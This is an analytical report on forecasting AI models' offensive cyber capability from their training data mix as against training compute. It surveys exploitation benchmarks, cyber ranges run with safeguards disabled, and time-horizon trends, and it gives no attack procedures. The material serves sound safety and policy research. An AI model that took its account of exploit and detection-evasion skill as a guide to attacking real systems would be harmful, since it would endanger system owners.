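# Predicting the offensive cyber capability of AI models from their training data

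## What goes into training and how cyber capability is measured

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Developers and regulators want to predict this capability before training ends. The indicator they use most often is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and some laws set thresholds on it. Developers can easily calculate it in advance, but it doesn't reflect what data the model trains on.

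Suppose two developers train models with the same amount of compute. One uses novels, news and ordinary web pages. The other adds software, security manuals and recordings of models working on a command line. Will the second model be better at attacking computers, and could anyone have predicted that from the training data? Most people would guess that it will be better, but that guess is not much use to a regulator without some idea of how much better, and at what kind of attack.

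### What a model trains on

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and code, split into short pieces called tokens, and learns to predict the next token. Post-training then shapes how the model acts and solves tasks. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

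Current models mostly do cyber work as agents, issuing a command, reading the output and then choosing the next command. The record of such a session, including its steps, tool calls and results, is called an agent run or trajectory. Developers can train later models on agent runs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own runs during training, so nobody can list all the training data before training begins.

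The data mix is the kinds of data a model trains on and the amount of each, across all of these stages. Four kinds are the likeliest to matter for cyber capability:

- Code, meaning ordinary software. An example is a short function that sorts a list of library books by author.
- Security writing, meaning prose about attack and defence, such as a vendor's notice that urges customers to install an update.
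- Exploit material, which shows how someone used a particular weakness. A harmless case is a student's account of a classroom puzzle whose "secret" password sat in plain view in the source of a web page.
- Agent runs, for instance a log in which a model opens a small project, runs its tests, sees one fail, corrects a misspelt variable name and runs them again.

These categories overlap. A code repository contains security fixes, which often reveal the weaknesses they repair, and agent runs contain a lot of code. Any figure for the share of security data therefore depends on how the data was sorted, and public documentation rarely goes into that much detail. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 92 open models and sorted their pretraining data into web, code, books, reference and academic text, with no separate category for security, because papers tend to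 describe data at about that level of detail.

### Compute, share and amount

A standard rule of thumb gives the compute of pretraining:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C comes out in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B:

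C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula has no term for the kind of token. A developer could replace every novel in the data with security writing of the same length and C would not change. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of a trillion tokens that are all the word "the". They also point out that researchers usually hold the training data and everything else constant when they study scaling laws, the formulas that link a model's size and number of tokens to how well it predicts text. The success of those laws is therefore not evidence that the data is unimportant.

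The share of a data type in a training mix is its fraction of all training tokens, and the amount is its absolute number of tokens. The two are easy to confuse. If exploit material makes up 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token mix, the model trains on 15 billion tokens of it. A model with 1% exploit material in a 1-trillion-token mix trains on only 10 billion tokens of it, a third less, even though the share is ten times as large.

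Either the share or the amount could plausibly be what matters. The share determines how strongly one kind of text influences the parameters relative to everything else, while the amount limits how many separate facts and techniques the model can be trained on. The amount is itself ambiguous, since 15 billion tokens may be 15 billion tokens of unique text or 1.5 billion repeated ten times. An experiment that raises the share while holding the total number of tokens fixed also raises the amount, so it cannot separate their effects.

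### What the tests measure

"Better at attacking computers" covers a range of skills, and the available tests catch different parts of it.

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. In WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a model picks one of four answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark tests knowledge, and a model can recognise the right answer about an attack technique without being able to carry it out.

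In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden string. Cybench, the best-known set, contains 40 CTF tasks from professional competitions, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* page, which tracks scores over time, lists Llama 3 70B at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 55%. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost six times the parameters of the 70B model, scored 8%, or three tasks instead of two. A difference of one task is too small to support a theory about data or compute.

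CTF targets are small and artificial. *CyberGym* (2025) instead tests models on 1,507 past bugs from 188 real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and must write an input that reproduces it, normally by making the program crash. The best systems reproduced about 20% of the bugs when the benchmark came out.

A crash is only one step toward a working attack, and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores the steps separately. Its 41 tasks are known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the patch that fixed the flaw and has 300 turns. It is scored on 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty line of code, through crashing the engine and gaining control over parts of its memory, to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. Each is checked automatically, with fresh random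 values on every attempt, so a model cannot pass by printing a plausible answer. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of the program, on a single bug. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 tasks.

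*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of software, with 898 real bugs from everyday programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that already triggers the bug and has two hours to turn it into unauthorised code execution. It must retrieve a hidden string to prove that it succeeded, and a second model then reads through the run to check that the first used the intended bug. Partial progress earns no credit. In the main runs, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

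The last type of test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Success on a range depends heavily on persistence and on keeping a plan coherent, and text about security would not obviously teach either.

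All of these scores also depend on how the testers ran the model. In the ExploitGym results, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It averaged 14 minutes and 54 calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6, so it may have scored lower because it stopped early. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried. No description of the training data can account for this variation, which makes it harder to compare models tested with different budgets or tools.

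### Which tests still have room

A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the highest possible mark, and cyber tests saturate quickly. OpenAI's results on its own CTF tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*). David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Axios, cited in Constantin 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

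Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Cybench and CyberGym as essentially saturated by June 2026. ExploitBench followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because older bugs might have appeared in training data, OpenAI also built a version from bugs of the previous three months. That version still leaves room for improvement, since Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI describes these newer scores as rates of code execution, while ExploitBench's original scoring also rewards partial progress, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

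ExploitGym also leaves room for higher scores, though less than current results suggest. Astra scored 42.4%, and in November a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5%, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reports. But the 898 bugs were not chosen for being exploitable, and the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of them permit code execution. On that estimate, GPT-6 Cyber's score is already about three quarters of the highest possible score.

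AI models have solved even the hardest of the ranges, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result is impressive, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes some large qualifications. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on isolated tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research, but only 52% on evading detection, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

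Saturation hides the effect of training data, because two models that score 100% look identical whatever they trained on, as do two models that score zero. The small models on which researchers can afford to vary the data would mostly score zero on ExploitGym, so they are given easier tests, often multiple-choice ones. The models that can do the hard tests come from companies that seldom publish their data mix, so findings about one group may not hold for the other.

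### Finding a weakness and using it

Vulnerability discovery is finding a security weakness in software, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker who starts without a known weakness needs to do both, but they require different skills. Much of discovery is reading source code closely. Exploit development, as Wang and colleagues describe it, requires precise reasoning about where things sit in a running program's memory, what the processor will do next, and how to get past successive defences. Seven of the eleven earlier benchmarks they compare do not test exploitation, and the four that do have at most 200 tasks each.

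Crash tests such as CyberGym fall between the two, so their scores are easy to misread. The model is told that a bug exists, so it has little to discover. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows only that the bug is reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching 40 bugs for which companies had paid rewards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%, while OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% and exploited 32.5%. A single "cyber score" for either agent would have hidden the gap between its patching and exploiting skills. Large-scale benchmarks that cover discovery are newer. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) follows 920 real vulnerabilities through discovery,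 proof of concept and patch.

Mythos Preview's gains were much clearer in building exploits than in finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend. Serious vulnerability reports from 21 organisations also rose sharply after the model's release, reaching 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But Anthropic was funding the search with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

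If the two skills vary independently across models like this, a change to the data mix could well improve one without changing the other. A finding that "security data improves cyber capability" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test used.

### What it means for a data mix to predict

In this report, the data mix "predicts" cyber capability if adding it to compute gives more accurate estimates of models' scores than compute alone. Testing this requires two formulas fitted to the same set of models with known scores. One estimates the score from compute alone, and the other uses both compute and the data mix. Both are then applied to models that were not used in the fitting, and the data mix counts as predictive if the second formula has the lower average error. The comparison must use unseen models because adding information nearly always improves the fit to the models already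 used.

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on ordinary benchmarks, none of them about security. Their baseline used the number of parameters and the number of tokens separately, which is somewhat harder to beat than compute alone. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, always guessing the middle score gave an average error of 11.79 percentage points. Predicting from parameters and tokens reduced the error to 8.08 points, and using a fuller description of each model reduced it to 6.93. This last step is a modest gain, removing about a seventh of the remaining error. Not all of that gain can be credited to the data, because the fuller description also included details of the models' architecture. The sample excluded every model that had been through post-training, the stage where agent runs are usually added.

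Training data can predict a skill without causing it. A company that collects a lot of exploit material probably also builds practice environments and hires security experts, so the data mix could serve as a marker for all of these. That is enough for a warning sign, but a developer who hopes to make a model safer by removing the data needs to know whether the data causes the skill, and only an experiment that changes the data and nothing else can show that.

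A warning sign is also harder to get right because it has to work on the next model, which will usually be larger than the models used to fit the formula. Liu and colleagues chose a method suited to estimates within the range of their sample, which they put at 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. The 15-trillion-token model in the worked example is well outside that range.

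## Statistics across models: what compute predicts and what it misses

The argument for using training compute to predict cyber capability is that more compute makes models more capable in general, and that more generally capable models are better at attacking computers. If both claims hold, forecasters can predict a model's cyber capability before training starts, without knowing whether its training data contains any security material.

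The first step rests on the scaling laws, and there is decent evidence for the second. AISI tested GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview and found them almost level on expert-level tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6% respectively. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI suggested that offensive skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If cyber capability depended on a special collection of security data, two rival companies would be unlikely to reach the same level at almost the same time. But rival companies hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so they may well have chosen similar data.

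Nobody can measure a model's general capability before the model exists, so a forecast made from compute has to predict general capability first and then use that prediction to estimate cyber capability. Any error in the first step carries over into the second.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Individual cyber tests saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index, the Cyber-ECI, in June 2026. In the easiest test, a model turns plain-language instructions into shell commands. The hardest include ExploitGym and AISI's cyber ranges. One test measures defence instead of attack.

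The index adapts Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which uses a method from educational testing. Each model gets one capability number, θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores at once, which makes it possible to compare two models that have few tests in common.

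The input scores differ in source and scoring method. Epoch AI took some from the developers' own reports and read others off published graphs. Some benchmarks allow a single attempt per task, while others count a task as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. Epoch AI also had to choose a maximum achievable score for benchmarks with faulty or impossible tasks. It chose 65% for ExploitGym and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

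The best scores since early 2025 have risen roughly linearly with release date. At that rate, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score about 7 months after its release, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large jumps on four benchmarks.

Testers worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and the stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. The early version's results were very close to GPT-5.5's. AISI saw a similar difference between checkpoints on The Last Ones, where a later one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The published results don't show whether the later version improved because of much more compute, more practice on security tasks, or something else. A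 forecast based on the compute planned for "Mythos Preview" would have been the same for both versions, even though their abilities were quite different.

The June index predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but one of its components, CyScenarioBench, gives some idea of progress since then. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on this benchmark, which tests attacks from start to finish. Irregular, which developed it, later measured 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. One benchmark is not enough to update the index, but it is a large step for the score to more than double between two models from the same company.

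### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Researchers collect tasks, estimate how long a human expert would need for each, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR developed the method for software engineering.

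In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a first attempt to apply time horizons to offensive security. In June 2025 he estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and that it was doubling roughly every 5 months. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

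Lyptus then ran a larger study with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both reached about 3 hours, above the fitted trends, as Jack Clark noted in *Import AI 452*.

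Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours is almost five doublings, which would take more than two years at 5.7 months each. Only about eight months separate the June 2025 estimate from the release of those two models, so most of the difference must come from how the two studies tested the models. Peters's first study, for instance, gave them only one attempt at each task.

AISI has its own series, which uses the stricter standard of 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from AISI's estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

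| Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, long trend | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent trend | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

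The last two rows are the best statistical support for treating cyber capability as part of general capability. Software engineering and hacking horizons have grown at similar rates, although METR's and AISI's lists of models differ slightly. This support is still weak because two skills can improve at the same speed for different reasons.

AISI is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI's latest result, from the Zero Energy range, gives some idea of speed and cost but is not a time horizon. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours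 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

### Why these are not trends over compute

Epoch AI, Lyptus and AISI all plotted capability against release date rather than compute, so their trends don't directly show that compute predicts cyber capability. Many things change from one model to the next, including compute, data, post-training methods and the software that runs the agent. The trends would rise whether the improvement came entirely from compute or entirely from data.

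Researchers would presumably have used compute if the figures had been available. To apply C = 6ND they need the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and the companies with the strongest models usually publish neither. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to estimate from outside, because 6ND does not cover the large number of attempts the model generates during training. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though the developer may still keep the number of tokens private.

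Something besides the amount of compute seems to have mattered a lot. The first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its general capabilities index have since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. Some of the difference may come from the extra compute that reasoning models use, but the timing suggests a change in how developers train models and what they train them on.

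*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons (plausible range 31% to 71%) came from algorithmic progress and the rest from compute. METR's software horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about 6.9 times a year. On the central estimate, more compute alone would have multiplied the horizon by about 2.8 a year, and algorithmic progress alone by about 2.4. This is a rough calculation about software tasks and may not hold for hacking. The estimate also has only two categories, so any benefit from better training data is counted as algorithmic progress.

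The same paper assumes that efficiency on a fixed task grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. If that holds for training, a compute threshold goes out of date quickly. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP this year would be matched next year by one trained with only 4 × 10²⁴, which a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover.

Results for open-weight models fit this picture, although they concern release dates and running costs instead of training compute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. An attempt at The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude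 model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices for running the models, so they indicate little about how much compute was used to train them.

The open models did worse on the range than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. If a single quantity such as compute or general capability determined cyber capability, a model that matched Opus 4.5 on one kind of test should have come close to it on the other. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

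Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses during the test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two ranges, found that performance rises log-linearly with this compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of progress. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it a second try at its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, with no additional training.

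### Small models and bugs that Mythos found

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, makes a more radical claim, that cyber capability does not scale smoothly with model size. Fort based the claim on a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of the main finds of its model Mythos Preview. He showed the faulty function to eight cheaper models, and all eight recognised the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token it processes.

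The main problem with the test is that Fort isolated the relevant code first, which he disclosed. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack after someone has taken away the hay. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and most of the work of finding a vulnerability is deciding where to look.

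False alarms are a second problem. Fort later showed six of the models the repaired version of the function, three times each. The models reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one was right all three times. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. The result shows that small models can describe this kind of flaw when given the function that contains it, but because every model passed, it can't show whether model size affects that ability.

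Fort has since replied, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, that critics confuse these toy experiments with AISLE's actual product, which found six confirmed flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had found one. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* also counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle. AISLE sells this product and chose the comparisons. Even if the comparisons are fair, they concern a complete system, where software built by security experts directs various models. That is a reason to doubt that training compute predicts what an attacker can do, but it doesn't show whether compute or training data is the better predictor.

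### Predicting scores from data as well as size

Unlike the trends over time, the study by Liu and colleagues includes training data. It covers 92 open models from 2019 to 2024 and twelve ordinary benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues collected what the developers had published about each model, including the percentage of its pretraining data in each broad category and the percentage in English. Many developers had published only part of this, so the researchers had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt, and used another language model to sort the texts into the same categories. They assumed that an unprompted model would produce roughly the kinds of text it trained on. This method worked well for web text, whose share of the output correlated at 0.92 with its share of the actual training data.

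They predicted scores with a set of decision trees, which sort models by a series of questions, such as whether code makes up more than a fifth of the data. They fitted the trees on two thirds of the models, predicted the scores of the remaining third, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the middle score | Size and tokens only | All features |
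|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (missing last words) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |

Model size and the number of training tokens account for most of the reduction in prediction error. On MMLU they remove about two thirds of the error, and the other features remove a further 11%. Across all the benchmarks, the extra gain from those other features ranged from 3% to 28%. This is good evidence for the first step of the case for compute, at least for knowledge and reasoning.

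HumanEval is the closest of these tests to hacking, and size and tokens remove less than a third of the error in predicting its scores. Some models write much better or worse code than others of their size, so data could matter more here. If hacking resembles programming in this respect, compute alone will predict it poorly. This is a guess, because none of the twelve benchmarks involves offensive security.

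Apart from model size and the number of training tokens, the share of code in the training data was one of the most important features. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that 15–25% gives a good balance. They also trained some small models to check this, with broadly similar results. Because the range is a compromise between code and language performance, a developer who cared only about code, or only about hacking, would probably go higher.

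The figures in the last column may somewhat overstate how much training data helps prediction. Many of the 92 models belong to families whose members share the same training data. If members of one family were used for both fitting and testing, the data mix could have helped partly by linking test models to relatives the trees had been fitted on. The full set of features also includes text written by the finished models, which isn't available before training. A data mix declared in advance would probably add less than the table suggests, unless it were more detailed than "web, code, books".

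A similar study of cyber capability would need models whose training data is published, including the security material, and whose scores come from the same test under the same token budget. It would also have to cover post-training. The trends from Epoch AI, Lyptus and AISI cannot replace such a study because they include no information about training data.

### When compute and data rise together

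Even with complete figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of compute from that of data. A company that can afford ten times as much compute can usually also afford more and better data, and it has more reason to look for that data because a larger model needs more tokens. Since compute and data tend to increase together, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other, a problem statisticians call confounding.

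Suppose that a model's score on some cyber test really depends on both:

score = a + b·log₁₀(C) + s·M

Suppose that ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that each additional 10 billion tokens of security data adds 5 points. Suppose also that developers who use ten times as much compute typically use 20 billion more tokens of security data. A researcher who looks only at compute will see scores rise by 10 + (5 × 2) = 20 points with each tenfold increase. Half of that rise comes from the security data, but the researcher can't tell this from compute alone.

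As long as every developer behaves in the usual way, the compute formula predicts perfectly. Adding the data mix would not improve it, and researchers might conclude that data is unimportant. The formula fails when a developer does something unusual. A developer who raises compute tenfold without adding security data gains 10 points instead of the predicted 20. A developer who adds two units of security data to a model of the same size gains 10 points where the formula predicts none, and a regulator who relied on compute would get no warning. The second case is more worrying and also costs less to bring about.

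The same problem affects findings about training data. Developers have changed their data over the years while also improving much else, so a model trained on more code may program better partly because it is newer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such effects of time and add that the models companies release openly may not be typical.

Comparing two skills within the same model holds compute constant. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano et al., 2026) tested seven small open models on writing code in Python, which is very common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. It found statistically significant differences between the two languages in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. An earlier study it cites found no significant differences between languages, but that study mostly compared common ones.

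A model's training compute is the same whether it is writing Python or Lua, so compute cannot explain a gap in performance between the two. The obvious explanation is that Python is more common in the training data, but the languages differ in other ways too, and one may be easier to write. Ruling that out would require training otherwise identical models with a larger share of Lua in their data and checking whether the gap closes.

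## Small-model experiments that vary the mix

Researchers can separate the effect of data from that of compute by training their own models. They give every model the same number of parameters and training tokens and change only the data mix, so any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the mix.

Changing the training mix can make a large difference to a model's scores. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, using a different mix of 25 billion tokens for each model. A compute threshold would treat these models as identical, because they have the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. On Lambada, where a model supplies the missing last word of a passage, their scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. On Social IQA, which has questions about everyday social situations, they ranged only from 32.4% to 33.9%.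 These ranges somewhat exaggerate the effect of the mix, because chance alone would spread the scores of 64 models.

A team mostly from Apple (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result with larger models in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*. They trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on the dataset's standard mix scored 25% on the general knowledge test MMLU, the score expected from random guessing. A model trained on a mix chosen by formula scored 37%.

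Repeating a frontier training run with dozens of data mixes would be too expensive, so researchers train many small models on different mixes, fit a formula that links the mix to the result, and use it to predict the result of a large run.

### How a data mixing law works

These formulas usually predict validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. Lower is better. One widely used formula comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*. They divide the training data into domains, such as code or books, and write the loss on domain i as

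L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij · r_j)

- L_i is the validation loss on domain i.
- r_j is the share of domain j in the training mix. The shares add up to 1.
- c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mix can remove.
- k_i is a positive number that sets the scale of the part the mix can change.
- t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. If it is negative, more of domain j lowers that loss.
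- exp is the exponential function, and Σ_j means adding up t_ij · r_j over all the training domains.

Researchers find the constants c, k and t by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. The constants hold for one model size and one number of training tokens. Only the differences between the t values matter. Because the shares always add up to 1, adding the same number to every t value would multiply the exponential by a constant, and changing k_i could cancel that out.

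Ye and colleagues found the exponential formula by training small models on five mixes of GitHub code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the result fell linearly as the share rose. They then made 32 mixes of code, web text and books, fitted the formula to 24 of them and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error for the loss on code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest loss.

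They also fitted the formula to five broader domains and found that the loss on a domain depended mainly on how much of that domain the model had trained on. Most pairs of domains hardly affected each other, but there were exceptions. For example, training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and training on symbolic data such as code raised the loss on prose. If security text follows the general pattern, the loss on it should depend mostly on its own share of the training data, but it overlaps so much with code that it could easily be an exception.

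### A worked example

Suppose a developer has web text, code and security text, and wants to predict the loss on security text. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let c = 1.5 and k = 1, and let t be 0 for web text, −0.5 for code and −4 for security text. The formula becomes

L = 1.5 + exp(−0.5 × code share − 4 × security share)

For a mix with 19% code and 1% security text, the exponent is −0.095 − 0.04 = −0.135. Its exponential is 0.874, so the predicted loss is 2.374. The table compares this mix with two alternatives.

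| Mix | Web text | Code | Security text | Exponent | Predicted loss on security text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.135 | 2.374 |
| More code | 70% | 29% | 1% | −0.185 | 2.331 |
| More security text | 76% | 19% | 5% | −0.295 | 2.245 |

With training compute held fixed, moving 10 percentage points of the mix from web text to code lowers the loss by 0.043. Moving 4 points from web text to security text lowers it by 0.129, about seven and a half times as much per point.

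At a loss of 2.374, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 9.3%, and at 2.245 the probability is 10.6%. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the improvement would make the model any better at breaking into a computer.

The full example would have three such equations, one for each kind of text, with 15 constants in all. A model trained on the mix with the most security text would probably do slightly worse on web text.

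### Predicting larger models

A formula fitted to small models is only useful if it also works for bigger ones. Ye and colleagues therefore trained models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixes. For each mix, they used ordinary scaling laws to estimate the loss after longer training and then the loss of a larger model, and they fitted the mixing law to these estimates. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the mix chosen using the law, it matched the final performance of the default mix in 73% of the training steps.

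RegMix predicts the loss from the mix without using scaling laws. It trained 512 tiny models, with 1 million parameters each, and fitted decision trees to the results. It assumes that if one mix beats another in tiny models, it will also do so in large ones. The predicted ranking of 64 larger models had a 97% correlation with the actual ranking, and the tiny models together used only about 2% of the compute of one larger model. This is impressive for so little compute, but a ranking has limited value as a warning, because it could show that one mix will produce a more dangerous model than another without showing whether either is dangerous.

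The Apple team put the mix and the scale of training into a single formula:

L = E + 1 / (Σ_i C_i · h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

h_i is domain i's share of the mix, N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. The last two terms are the usual scaling law, and the fraction before them adds the effect of the mix. Because the terms are added, this version implies that the best mix is the same at every scale. Shukor and colleagues also tried a "joint" version, in which the benefit of more parameters and tokens depends on the mix.

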